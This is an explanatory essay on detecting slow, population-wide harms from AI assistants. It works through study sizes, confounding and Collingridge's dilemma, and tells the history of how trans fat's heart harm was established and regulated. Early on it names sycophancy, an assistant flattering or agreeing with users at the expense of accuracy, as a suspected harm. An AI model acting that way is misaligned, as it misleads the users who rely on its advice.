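# Detecting slow, widespread harms from AI assistants before they become hard to reverse

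## Why slow, widespread harms escape notice

AI assistants are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them to look things up, write, study, talk over personal troubles and, increasingly, carry out tasks. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one person in seven.

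Diffuse harms are hard to notice because they may take years to build up and are spread so thinly over so many people that nobody can trace a single case to its cause. Most of the harms that societies know how to handle are accidents, such as a brake failure or a batch of milk that makes a town ill. The injury follows closely on its cause, so an investigator can start from an identifiable victim and work backwards. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives an example of a diffuse harm in hiring. If a program rejects a job applicant outright, the applicant can see it and complain. If it ranks certain applicants a little lower every time, the effect over many applications may be just as serious but far less visible.

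Researchers suspect AI assistants of causing three slow, widespread harms. Some users may develop emotional dependence, relying on a chatbot for emotional needs so heavily that it causes distress or displaces other relationships. Others may lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a tool does the work (deskilling), and may give up sooner when they have to manage alone. Assistants may also change what people believe and how they express themselves, especially if a model is prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers don't yet know how common or serious these harms are across a population. Any account of them should also include the benefits of AI. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of patients who use AI to understand medical terms and chatbots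 that provide mental health support to people who have little access to it.

### Exposure, latency and entrenchment

In epidemiology, the study of what causes illness in populations, exposure means contact with a suspected cause. A yes or no doesn't describe exposure to an AI assistant well, because the amount, duration and kind of use all matter. Two teenagers may both talk to a chatbot every day, one to check algebra homework and the other to confide in it at night. A researcher who records both as "daily users" loses what is probably the most important difference between them.

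Latency, the time between first exposure and the point at which anyone can observe the harm, can be very long. According to the forever-chemicals essay, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont realised around 1961 that low doses of the synthetic chemicals now called PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public science took decades to catch up. Meanwhile, the chemicals spread into raincoats, food packaging and eventually water supplies.

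That last development is an example of entrenchment, which means that a product is so built into habits, skills, markets or institutions that removing it is difficult or harmful. Latency makes this problem worse because the product becomes entrenched during the years when the harm is hidden.

A surrogate marker, an early measurable change that stands in for a later harm, can shorten the wait for evidence. Blood cholesterol is one such marker for heart disease. It can change measurably within weeks, whereas researchers might wait many years for enough heart attacks to compare. Relying on a marker requires an extra inference, because it can change without the harm ever following. Parikh and colleagues think the right instruments for measuring the health effects of AI use do not yet exist.

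### A worked example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a common problem such as depression affects 5% of people each year, and that using a certain product raises the yearly risk to 5.25%. The added risk to each user is very small, one extra case a year for every 400 users, but among 100 million users it adds 250,000 cases a year.

A doctor whose 2,000 patients all use an AI product might see about 105 cases of an illness a year, when there would have been about 100 without it. Chance alone commonly moves such a count up or down by ten, so the doctor would not notice the five extra cases. Of every 21 users who fall ill, 20 would have fallen ill anyway, and no examination can identify the other one.

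Somebody therefore has to compare large groups. How large depends on the size of the difference and on how often the researchers are prepared to be wrong. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people needed in each group, p₁ is the proportion who suffer the outcome without the product, and p₂ is the proportion who suffer it with the product. The significance level, α, is the risk of finding a difference when none exists. Researchers usually set it at 5%, which makes the first z-value 1.960. β is the risk of missing a real effect. Researchers usually accept 20%, which leaves an 80% chance of detecting the effect (the study's "power") and makes the second z-value 0.842.

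The first factor is then (1.960 + 0.842)², or about 7.85. The square bracket comes to 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.0525 × 0.9475, or about 0.0972. The two proportions differ by 0.0025, and the square of that is 0.00000625. So

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0972 / 0.00000625 ≈ 122,000

in each group, or nearly a quarter of a million people in all. Now let the product raise the risk to 6.15% instead. The bracket hardly changes, at 0.1052, but the difference is now 0.0115 and its square about 0.000132, and n drops to about 6,200. The squared difference in the denominator is what makes small effects so expensive: halve the effect, and the study must be about four times as large.

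| Yearly risk among users (5% without the product) | Extra cases a year among 100 million users | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 250,000 | about 122,000 |
| 5.5% | 500,000 | about 31,000 |
| 6.15% | 1,150,000 | about 6,200 |
| 10% | 5,000,000 | about 430 |

If the true effect were the quarter-point rise, even a study with 6,200 people in each group would have only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. Otherwise, the study would find no significant difference, and a hurried reader would conclude that the product was safe. Gan warns against that conclusion, since a non-significant result may mean only that the sample was too small.

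Small benefits are hard to detect for the same reason. A product that lowered the risk from 5% to 4.75% would spare 250,000 people a year, but researchers would need about 116,000 people in each group to show it. False alarms are also easy to produce. If researchers test a harmless product against 20 outcomes at the 5% level, they should expect, on average, one "significant" result by chance.

### Telling a cause from a coincidence

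A large sample protects against chance but not against confounding, a false or distorted link that arises because users and non-users already differed in other ways. Suppose that loneliness doubles the risk of depression, that 26% of a product's users are lonely compared with 20% of non-users, and that the product itself has no effect. If 5% of non-users become depressed, 5.25% of users will. These are the same figures as in the example above, and a study of ten million people would only make the false link look more certain. Parikh and colleagues raise this problem for chatbots and teenage depression, since adolescents prone to depression may be more likely to seek support from a chatbot. Confounding can also hide a harm. In the US survey they analyse, about 20% of college-educated adults used AI daily, compared with 8% of adults without a college education, and educated people tend to be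 healthier to begin with.

A randomised trial prevents confounding by assigning people by chance to use the product or go without it. The groups then start out alike, apart from chance differences, even in traits nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute later differences to the exposure. But few people would let a scientist decide for ten years whether they may use an assistant, so trials tend to be short and their tasks narrow. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory, which may reveal a mechanism but not the effects of years of eating that way.

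A cohort study follows a group over time and compares outcomes by level of exposure. It can run for decades and include hundreds of thousands of people, as is needed to detect a small, slow effect. But the participants choose their own exposure, which allows confounding. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but they have to assume that the others are unimportant.

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control, such as a local ban or a staggered launch, changes exposure for some people and not others. If one city bans a product and its neighbour does not, for reasons unrelated to health, comparing the two can come close to a randomised trial. However, researchers cannot arrange such events, and the city may have changed its schools or policing in the same year, which could also explain any difference.

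These methods do not always give the same results. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects. Reviewers who give the trials more weight often argue that the worries are overstated. But both sets of results could be accurate, because spending a few weeks away from a platform that all one's friends still use is different from growing up in a society without it.

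Making a study larger also does not help if everyone in it has the same exposure. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, Rose (1985) pointed out that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a necessary cause of a disease, studies that compare its members will miss that cause and find only what makes some of them more susceptible. Rose gave the example of Scotland, where everyone's drinking water is soft. A study within Scotland of whether soft water does harm would have been futile, and the possible effect became recognisable only when researchers looked at regions with a wider range of water hardness. Exposure to AI assistants is not yet universal, but unexposed people are becoming scarcer, and even people who never use a chatbot may be affected by other people's use.

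### Collingridge's dilemma

Even if researchers find a harm, it may be too late to do much about it. The best-known account of this difficulty is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. While a technology is young, society could change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In response, Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose errors people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, keeping alternatives alive, and continuing to monitor a technology after it has become entrenched.

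AI assistants can spread widely before a slow harm appears. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in late 2022. A harm that takes five years to appear would first be visible around the end of 2027, when well over a billion people would already be using the product.

The main objection to Collingridge is that people have controlled dangerous technologies in time, which the dilemma in its starkest form would rule out. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, makes this case with examples that include cleaner cars and the long decline in fatal air accidents. New technologies often do damage through mechanisms that are already well understood. Chemists who know what exhaust gases do to lungs don't have to wait for each new engine to find out. Regulators may act only after millions of dirty cars are on the road, but they tend to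 catch up.

This is a convincing reply to fatalism, but it is less reassuring about AI assistants. The same article finds that control has been hardest where the risk depends on how people respond to a technology and where the technology is loosely defined, a category in which it includes artificial intelligence. Catching up late also counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. Unlike a chemical in the groundwater, software can be changed for every user within days, but its maker cannot so easily restore a skill that users have lost or a friendship they have let lapse.

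### Food as a precedent

Food regulators have faced this combination before. Nearly everyone consumes food ingredients in small daily doses for a lifetime. The diseases these ingredients may contribute to are common and have many other causes, and the manufacturer usually knows more about the product than anyone else does. Two examples are especially useful. The history of trans fat, an industrial fat whose harm to the heart took decades to establish, helps explain how people find and eliminate a diffuse harm. The American rule known as GRAS ("generally recognized as safe"), which lets manufacturers judge their own ingredients safe, raises the question of who has to look for such harms.

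The main practical limit of the comparison with dietary fat is that AI keeps changing. A given fat stays the same for decades, so findings about it accumulate. Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University warned in *Science* in 2025 that research on online harms is too slow to keep up with the technology. Matias said that technology products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, and that research can be out of date before it is complete. Researchers may be able to get around this by studying features that outlast any single model, such as flattery or a memory of past conversations, rather than particular branded products.

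The benefits of an assistant can also be hard to replace. A baker can swap one fat for another with little loss to the customer, but an assistant may be the only tutor, translator or patient listener some users have. Parikh and colleagues expect that the relation between use and effect may not run in one direction, with benefits at moderate levels of use and harms at the extremes. A false alarm that took a useful assistant away from millions of people would also be a diffuse harm, about as hard to measure as the harms the alarm was meant to prevent.

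The comparison is weakest when the suspected harm is a change in belief. A heart attack is bad for patients whatever their politics, but somebody who drops an error after a good argument with a chatbot is better off. Calling a change in belief harmful requires saying which beliefs people ought to hold, or at least which ways of changing them are fair. Limits on what an assistant may say also raise questions of free expression that chemical regulators don't have to answer. Emotional dependence fits the food model better, since it involves distress that researchers can try to measure. Lost skill falls somewhere between, since few people regret being unable to use a slide rule, but most would mind a doctor who could no longer read an X-ray unaided.

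## How the harm of trans fat was found

Most of the industrial trans fat that people ate came from partially hydrogenated oil (PHO), which is vegetable oil hardened with hydrogen. The German chemist Wilhelm Normann developed the process in 1901. In 1911 the American company Procter & Gamble used it to make Crisco, a cooking fat sold to home cooks as a substitute for lard. Strong evidence that PHO contributes to heart disease appeared only in the early 1990s, about eighty years later, and by then nearly every American was eating it.

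### A cheap fat with a healthy reputation

Fats consist mostly of fatty acids, which are chains of carbon atoms. In a saturated fatty acid, single bonds join all the carbon atoms and the chain is straight. An unsaturated fatty acid has at least one double bond, which in natural vegetable oils bends the chain. *Molecular Approaches Reduce Saturates and Eliminate trans Fats in Food Oils* describes how manufacturers heat vegetable oil with hydrogen gas and a nickel catalyst, so that hydrogen attaches to the double bonds and turns them into single ones. They usually stop partway, and by then many of the remaining double bonds have changed from the bent form (cis) to a straighter one (trans).

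Straighter chains pack together more closely, so the fat melts at a higher temperature. *Dietary fatty acids with trans unsaturation* reports that oleic acid, the main fatty acid in olive oil, melts at 13.2 °C, while its trans counterpart melts at 44.0 °C and the saturated fatty acid of the same length melts at 69.6 °C. Bakers could therefore use a solid fat made from cheap liquid oil. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Shining the Spotlight on Trans Fats*, partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs) also kept longer than ordinary oils and withstood repeated frying. By the early 1990s, trans fat supplied 2% to 3% of the calories in the average American diet.

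PHOs also benefited from suspicion of another fat. In the 1950s, the American physiologist Ancel Keys argued that saturated fat raised blood cholesterol and so caused heart disease. Newport and Dayrit (2024), in *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, reproduce the formula that Keys published in 1957:

ΔChol = 2.74 ΔS − 1.31 ΔP

ΔChol is the change in blood cholesterol, in milligrams per decilitre, while ΔS and ΔP are the changes in the percentage of calories from saturated and polyunsaturated fat. People who switched 5% of their calories from saturated to polyunsaturated fat could expect their cholesterol to fall by about 20 milligrams per decilitre. The formula has no term for trans fat, because Keys graded fats by how saturated they were and counted trans fat under S. In 1961 Keys's team found that hydrogenated safflower oil led to higher cholesterol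 than the natural oil did, but they fitted the result into the formula with a minor adjustment. Most heart specialists accept the case against saturated fat. Newport and Dayrit reject it altogether, but their account of the formula does not depend on that dispute.

The American Heart Association's first dietary advice, also from 1961, defined saturated fat as the fat in milk, cream, butter, cheese and meat. Margarine was not on the list, and it contained no cholesterol and less saturated fat than butter, so people who followed the advice often ate more trans fat. Health campaigners encouraged restaurants to make the same change. KASU's *The forgotten fascinating saga of Crisco* (2012) recounts that when Burger King switched to PHOs in 1986, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, called it "a great boon to Americans' arteries". Walter Willett, the Harvard epidemiologist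 who later did much to establish the harm, recalled in Science History Institute's *Salts fat chance* that many doctors had built careers on telling people to eat margarine instead of butter.

### Early warnings

In 1956, the British nutritionist Hugh Sinclair suggested in *The Lancet* that hydrogenated fats were linked to the rise of atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. Fred Kummerow, a biochemist at the University of Illinois, read the paper and arranged with a nearby hospital to study arteries from patients who had died of heart disease. He told Yates in *100-year-old trans fat pioneer celebrates news of an FDA ban* that he found trans fat in the tissue. Kummerow published his first warning in 1957. His group also found that trans fatty acids made up between 23% and 42% of the shortenings and margarines then on sale. Bangor Daily News' *Professor who campaigned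 to ban trans fats dies at 102* (2017) describes his later experiments on rats, which developed atherosclerosis on a diet containing trans fat and largely recovered when he removed it.

Others joined him in the 1970s. Kummerow reported damage to the arteries of pigs, and Mary Enig of the University of Maryland showed that heart disease had increased along with trans fat consumption. Yet Willett wrote in Scientific American's *The Scientific Case for Banning Trans Fats* that both the food industry and heart-disease specialists dismissed these concerns. Two reviews commissioned by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded in 1976 and 1985 that the evidence as a whole did not show harm, according to CSPI's *Artificial Trans Fat*.

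The reviewers were mistaken, but the evidence they had was weak. Most Americans ate trans fat, so a pathologist would expect to find some in almost any body, sick or healthy. Rats and pigs process fat differently from people. Enig's correlation was weak evidence because cigarette smoking and car ownership had also risen over much of the same period. Kummerow observed that heart disease began to decline after 1968, when manufacturers reduced the trans fat in their products under pressure from him and others, but that correlation has the same weakness.

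Most of the early human experiments measured total cholesterol, which was a poor guide to trans fat's harm. Michael Peterson and Kirsten Zu of the consultancy Gradient explain in *Trans Fats* (Food Safety Magazine, 2016) that early trials generally found that trans fat raised total cholesterol less than saturated fat did. That was correct, but it made trans fat look less harmful than saturated fat. Total cholesterol combines two components that have opposite associations with heart disease, and later evidence showed that trans fat changes both for the worse.

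### The Dutch feeding trial

In the 1980s, the Dutch Heart Foundation asked Martijn Katan, a nutrition researcher at Wageningen, what was in the diet margarines it recommended. Kleis reports in *Wageningen discovery prevented many heart attacks* that Katan found no trans fat in the diet margarines but a great deal in cheap hard margarines and frying fats. He also found that scientists generally assumed trans fat was harmless without really knowing what it did in the body. In 1987 the foundation paid for a doctoral student, Ronald Mensink, to work on related questions.

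*Effect of Dietary Trans Fatty Acids* (Mensink and Katan, 1990) reported the decisive experiment. The 34 women and 25 men in the study, whose average age was about 25, each ate three diets for three weeks apiece, in random order. The diets had the same nutrients except for one-tenth of the calories, which came from oleic acid in one diet, its trans form in another and saturated fat in the third. The researchers then measured low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, the "bad" kind that clogs arteries, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the "good" kind that is more plentiful in people with less heart disease.

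| Source of one-tenth of calories | LDL (mmol per litre) | HDL (mmol per litre) | LDL divided by HDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oleic acid | 2.67 | 1.42 | 1.88 |
| Trans fat | 3.04 | 1.25 | 2.43 |
| Saturated fat | 3.14 | 1.42 | 2.21 |

Saturated fat raised LDL slightly more than trans fat did, but only trans fat also lowered HDL, so it produced the worst ratio of LDL to HDL. Compared with oleic acid, trans fat raised the sum of LDL and HDL by 0.20, and saturated fat raised it by 0.47. Anyone who looked only at that sum would have thought trans fat less than half as bad as saturated fat, which is how earlier researchers had missed its effect on the ratio.

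Fifty-nine people were enough because the researchers didn't have to wait for rare events. They measured cholesterol, which can change in everybody, used a large dose, and compared each participant's levels on different diets. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in LDL (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 0.28 to 0.45. Katan was still so surprised that he asked whether Mensink had switched any figures around, but Mensink had already checked them ten times.

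Oil manufacturers fairly objected that the participants had eaten far more trans fat than ordinary people. The Dutch volunteers got 10% of their calories from it, while the average American got 2% to 3%. IFT's *Translating nutrition innovation into practice*, an article by researchers with ties to the food company Nestlé, credits a second Dutch trial in 1992 with answering this objection. Peter Zock and Katan used a lower dose and found proportionally smaller effects. *Dietary trans fatty acids* (Judd and colleagues, 1994) reports a trial that fed 58 American men and women each of four diets for six weeks. LDL was 6.0% higher when trans fat supplied 3.8% of calories and 7.8% higher when it supplied 6.6%. HDL fell slightly, and only at the larger dose. Taken with the 1990 trial, these results suggest that LDL rises by roughly 1.2% to 1.6% for every percentage point of calories from trans fat.

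None of this showed that trans fat caused heart attacks. LDL was a well-supported surrogate marker, but HDL has since proved a poor one, because drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks. The effect on cholesterol was also barely visible in everyday life. *Trans-fatty acid intake in relation to serum lipid concentrations in adult men* (1992) studied 748 men and found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.09 between trans fat intake and cholesterol, so trans fat accounted for less than 1% of the differences in cholesterol between them.

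### The nurses

The evidence on disease itself came from the Nurses' Health Study, a cohort of 121,700 American nurses. Researchers set it up in 1976, mainly to investigate the long-term effects of contraceptive pills. In 1980 Willett's group sent the nurses a detailed questionnaire about their diet. Willett worried that hydrogenation altered fatty acids the body needs, so the group also estimated how much trans fat the nurses ate. Food labels did not list trans fat, so the researchers had to build their own database of how much each product contained and update it as recipes changed.

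In *Intake of trans fatty acids and risk of coronary heart disease*, Willett and colleagues (1993) followed 85,095 of these women for eight years. They excluded women already diagnosed with heart disease, stroke, diabetes or high cholesterol, because these women might have changed their diet on a doctor's advice. During the study, 431 women had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease, the narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. The risk was 1.50 times as high in the fifth of women who ate the most trans fat as in the fifth who ate the least, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.12 to 2.00.

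The 50% increase was small in absolute terms because these women were mostly healthy and few of them developed coronary disease, about five in every thousand. If the figure was four in a thousand in the lowest fifth, it would have been about six in the highest.

The researchers then adjusted for other known risk factors and for vitamins, fibre and other kinds of fat, and the relative risk hardly changed. It was higher, at 1.67, among the 69,181 women who had eaten about the same amount of margarine for the previous ten years. This would be expected if trans fat does its damage slowly, because a single questionnaire reflects long-term exposure best in people whose habits are stable. But the interval for this group, 1.05 to 2.66, is too wide to show that this difference was real.

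Other data also suggest that the harm takes years to appear. *Margarine intake and subsequent coronary heart disease in men* (1997) followed 832 men from Framingham, Massachusetts, for 21 years after asking them what they had eaten on one day in the late 1960s. Those who ate more margarine had more heart disease, but only in the second half of the period, so a ten-year follow-up would not have shown the link. But one day's meals are a crude measure of a man's diet, so the exact timing deserves little weight.

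### Conflicting evidence from body fat

People forget what they eat, and some misreport it. Body fat seemed to offer a more objective record because it reflects the kinds of fat a person has eaten. In *Concentration of transunsaturated fatty acids in the adipose body tissue of decedents* (1983), Thomas, Winter and Scott compared the body fat of 136 people who had died of heart disease with that of 95 who had died of other causes, and found more trans fat in the first group.

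Two larger studies in the same 1995 issue of *The Lancet* did not show that trans fat was harmful. *Adipose-tissue isomeric trans-fatty-acids and risk of myocardial-infarction in 9 countries* (Aro et al., 1995) compared body fat samples from 671 men who had just had a heart attack and 717 who never had. Trans fat made up 1.61% of the fatty acids in the first group and 1.57% in the second, practically no difference. *Trans isomers of oleic and linoleic acids in adipose tissue* (Roberts, Wood et al., 1995) found slightly less trans fat in 66 men who had died suddenly of heart disease (2.68%) than in 286 healthy men (2.86%). Taken at face value, the second result would suggest that trans fat was protective.

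These results justified caution at the time, but they contradict the nurses' study less than they seem to. Aro and colleagues estimated the odds of a heart attack in the highest quarter at 0.97 times those in the lowest, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.67, which includes the nurses' figure of 1.50. When they excluded the Spanish centres, where trans fat levels were far lower than elsewhere, risk tended to be higher in the upper quarters, though the trend was not statistically significant. They said they could not rule out an effect in populations that ate a lot of trans fat. The study of sudden deaths had only 66 cases, too few to support a firm conclusion. Tissue samples also include trans fat that occurs naturally in small amounts in milk and beef, and scientists still disagree about whether that kind is equally harmful.

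Reviewers in the mid-1990s therefore interpreted the same literature differently. Willett and Ascherio (1994), in *Trans fatty acids*, called it strong evidence of a causal link, while *Trans fatty acids and coronary heart disease risk* (1995) called it equivocal.

### Why the trials and the cohort needed each other

Willett and Ascherio had the better argument, because the feeding trials and the nurses' study had different weaknesses. The main doubt about the nurses' study was confounding, and it was a serious one. Much of the nurses' trans fat came from margarine, biscuits, cake and white bread, and women who eat a lot of those may differ from other women in ways that no questionnaire records. Data from the same cohort later suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women's hearts, but a large randomised trial found in 2002 that it did not.

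But confounding could not explain why LDL rose in Dutch volunteers who ate the three diets in random order. The trials left open whether three weeks of altered cholesterol would lead to disease, whereas the study of nurses recorded disease itself. If trans fat were harmless, the two findings would have needed separate explanations, and it would have been a coincidence that both suggested harm.

A single randomised trial measuring heart attacks would have been more convincing than either, but it was hardly feasible. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a rise from four cases per thousand to six over eight years would require about 19,500 people in each group. Davy and Davy (2019), in *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*, put the cost of food and paper supplies in a feeding study at $25 to $30 per person per day. At the lower price, feeding 39,000 people for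 eight years would cost nearly $3 billion, and the researchers would have to give half of them a fat they suspected was harmful.

Longer follow-up and more cohorts strengthened the case. In *Dietary fat intake and risk of coronary heart disease in women*, Oh and colleagues (2005) analyzed 20 years of data on the nurses, including 1,766 cases of coronary heart disease, and still found a higher risk among women who ate more trans fat. Davy and Davy cite a pooled analysis of several cohorts in which people who got an extra 2% of their calories from trans fat had 23% more coronary disease.

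### From relative risk to deaths

To turn a relative risk into a number of deaths, researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without the exposure. Suppose that everyone gets 2% of calories from trans fat, and that this raises the risk of coronary death by 23%. For every 100 people who would have died of coronary disease anyway, 123 now do. The share of deaths due to trans fat is therefore

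(1.23 − 1) / 1.23 ≈ 18.7%

Coronary disease killed roughly 500,000 Americans a year in the early 1990s. Multiplying that number by 18.7% gives about 93,000 deaths a year.

A second method starts from cholesterol. If the changes in the 1990 trial are scaled down from 10% of calories to 2%, LDL rises by 0.074 and HDL falls by 0.034, so the ratio of LDL to HDL goes from 1.88 to 1.98. If we assume, for illustration, that each full point on that ratio raises the risk of coronary death by half, then 0.1 of a point raises it by 5%. Trans fat would then account for 0.05 / 1.05, or 4.8%, of coronary deaths, which is about 24,000 a year.

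Both calculations use the same diet and the same number of coronary deaths, yet one result is almost four times the other. Published estimates varied similarly. *Health Effects of Trans Fatty Acids* (Ascherio and Willett, 1997) conservatively estimated 30,000 American deaths a year from the effects on cholesterol alone, and noted that the cohort studies were consistent with that number or a larger one. Qatar Tribune's *The worst fat in the food supply* gives a range of 30,000 to 100,000. The higher estimates include any harm that trans fat does by other routes, such as inflammation, but also any confounding left in the cohort studies, which the lower estimates avoid by counting only the harm explained by cholesterol.

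Estimates of deaths also depend on assumptions about diet. If Americans got 3% of their calories from trans fat instead of 2%, the cohort method would give about 130,000 deaths. The Dutch had been eating more than that, and the Seven Countries Study's *Trans fat and coronary heart disease* calculates that a fall of 2.4 percentage points between 1985 and 1995 could have prevented 4,600 of about 20,000 coronary deaths a year in the Netherlands. Replacing trans fat with butter would save fewer lives than replacing it with olive oil. Some large figures, such as the Harvard school's estimate of a quarter of a million a year, include heart attacks as well as deaths.

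All these calculations assume that small amounts of trans fat do proportionally small amounts of harm. Peterson and Zu argue that the body may compensate for low doses, in which case the estimates are too high for people who eat little trans fat. The trials don't rule this out, because even the lowest dose Judd and colleagues tested was above the American average. The total number of deaths is therefore uncertain by several-fold, but even the low estimate is large for an ingredient with no known nutritional benefit.

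### What made detection possible

The nurses' cohort was already running when Willett became interested in trans fat. Recruiting more than 100,000 people and keeping in touch with them is the slow and expensive part of such a study, and the researchers had done it for another reason. Adding questions about another possible cause of disease cost little. Nurses were also good participants because they can usually report a diagnosis accurately, and medical records can confirm a heart attack.

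The researchers asked about diet again every few years to follow changes in what the women ate. They used a database to convert answers about margarine and biscuits into grams of trans fat. Almost all the women ate some trans fat, but the highest fifth ate considerably more than the lowest, so the study could compare them. If everyone had eaten the same amount, the study would have failed in the way Rose described for soft water in Scotland.

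The short trials were useful because the mechanism was known. Decades of research had already connected LDL cholesterol with heart disease, so a change in LDL after three weeks was a reason for concern.

Willett's group started collecting data on trans fat in 1980, when the evidence was still weak and many doctors were recommending margarine. If they had waited for the Dutch result before collecting this data from the nurses, eight years of follow-up would have ended in 1998 instead of 1988.

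## How trans fat was defended, labelled and removed

In January 1993 the FDA decided what American food labels had to list and left out trans fat. The agency thought a requirement was premature because experts did not yet agree on how trans fat affected health, according to *Food Labeling* (2003), the FDA rule that eventually reversed the decision. The FDA withdrew its last permissions for partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs) in December 2023, almost 31 years after it left trans fat off the label.

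| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | CSPI petitions for trans fat labelling | – |
| September 1995 | Industry-backed panel calls the evidence equivocal | 1 year 7 months |
| November 1999 | FDA proposes a label | 4 years 2 months |
| July 2003 | FDA issues the labelling rule (Denmark limits trans fat the same year) | 3 years 8 months |
| 2004 | CSPI petitions to end the GRAS status of PHOs | about 1 year |
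| January 2006 | Labelling becomes compulsory | 1 to 2 years |
| December 2006 | New York City restricts trans fat in restaurants | 11 months |
| 2009 | Kummerow petitions for a ban | 2 to 3 years |
| August 2013 | Kummerow sues the FDA | about 4 years |
| November 2013 | FDA tentatively finds that PHOs are not GRAS | 3 months |
| June 2015 | FDA makes the finding final | 1 year 7 months |
| June 2018 | Manufacturers must stop most uses | 3 years |
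| January 2021 | Last date for selling remaining stock | 2 years 6 months |
| December 2023 | Clean-up rule takes effect | 3 years |

### The campaign for a label

CSPI had praised Burger King's switch to PHOs in 1986, but changed its position because of the studies of the early 1990s. In October 1993 it sent the FDA its own measurements of the trans fat in foods such as French fries and chicken nuggets, and in February 1994 it filed a formal petition. CSPI's main complaint, according to The Seattle Times' *Trans fat labeling rule took decades* (2003), was that foods sold as lean and good for the heart often contained trans fat that shoppers could not see. It asked the FDA to include trans fat in the saturated fat figure, so that the label would show a single number for fats that harm the heart.

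Few public health groups shared its concern. Newport and Dayrit report that in 1995 the American Heart Association began letting manufacturers put its heart-health mark on margarines containing trans fat.

In September of that year, the food industry gained a substantial scientific defence from an expert panel's review, *Trans fatty acids and coronary heart disease risk*. The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a research body funded largely by food and chemical companies, had commissioned it. The panel called trans fat's link with heart disease equivocal and its effect on HDL unclear. It noted that PHOs lowered LDL when they replaced fats rich in saturates, but raised it when they replaced the same oils unhydrogenated. Both findings were correct, and the first helped anyone defending margarine against butter. The panel also contrasted the evidence on trans fat with the "extensive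 data" against saturated fat, but this was partly because scientists had studied saturated fat intensively for decades longer. Other scientists published strong dissents.

The FDA took nearly six years to respond to CSPI's petition with a proposal. It then received more than 1,650 letters and reopened the comment period twice. According to CSPI's *NAS panel*, the agency also waited for a report from the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academy of Sciences. That report, published in 2002, advised people to eat as little trans fat as they could while still eating an adequate diet.

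In September 2001 John Graham, the White House official in charge of reviewing federal regulations, urged the health department to finish the rule. Graham had consulted both Willett and ILSI. He told The Seattle Times that ILSI's scientists said they had funded a series of experiments largely because Willett had not persuaded them, and that the results confirmed important parts of his theory. In his letter to the department, Graham cited the FDA's estimate that labelling would prevent 2,500 to 5,600 deaths a year within ten years of taking effect. On those figures, each year of delay would eventually lead to thousands of deaths, although some of the delay produced better evidence.

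The FDA issued the rule on 11 July 2003, nine years and five months after the petition, and gave companies until January 2006 to comply.

### What the label changed

CSPI originally wanted one combined figure, but the final rule put trans fat on its own line. In *Ask Not What Product Labeling Can Do For You*, the sociologist Schleifer analyses the letters that companies and trade associations sent to the FDA and finds that they strongly favoured the separate line. With a combined figure, a company that replaced PHOs with a more saturated fat might have seen no improvement on its label. With a separate line, it could advertise zero grams of trans fat. The snack maker Frito-Lay was already working on new sunflower varieties, and the seed company Monsanto on new soybeans, to supply replacement oils. The FDA also wanted companies to change their recipes. It dropped a proposed footnote advising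 people to keep their trans fat intake as low as possible, which would have been a more direct warning to shoppers.

By 2009, according to the main packaged-food trade association, companies had reformulated at least 10,000 products. This protected people who never read a label.

In the FDA's *Tentative Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2013), the agency estimated that average intake of trans fat from PHOs had fallen from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to 1.3 grams in 2010 and 1.0 gram in 2012. The total fall is

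(4.6 − 1.0) / 4.6 ≈ 78%

The first estimate covers adults and the later ones cover everyone aged two or over, though the FDA thought this made little difference. Blood tests offer a separate check. Government scientists found that trans fat levels in the blood of non-Hispanic white adults fell by an average of 58% between 2000 and 2009. Blood levels should fall by less than intake of industrial trans fat, because blood also contains natural trans fat, which the label did little to change. The FDA estimated natural intake at 1.2 grams a day in 2003. If natural intake stayed the same, total intake fell from 5.8 grams a day to 2.5 grams by 2010, a fall of 57%, very close to the change in blood levels.

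Some people ate more trans fat than the averages suggest. In 2012, people who always chose the brands with the most trans fat would have eaten about 2.1 grams a day. The label did not always help them, because companies could declare zero if a serving contained less than 0.5 grams. Someone who ate five servings a day with 0.4 grams in each would have consumed 2 grams of trans fat from foods labelled as having none.

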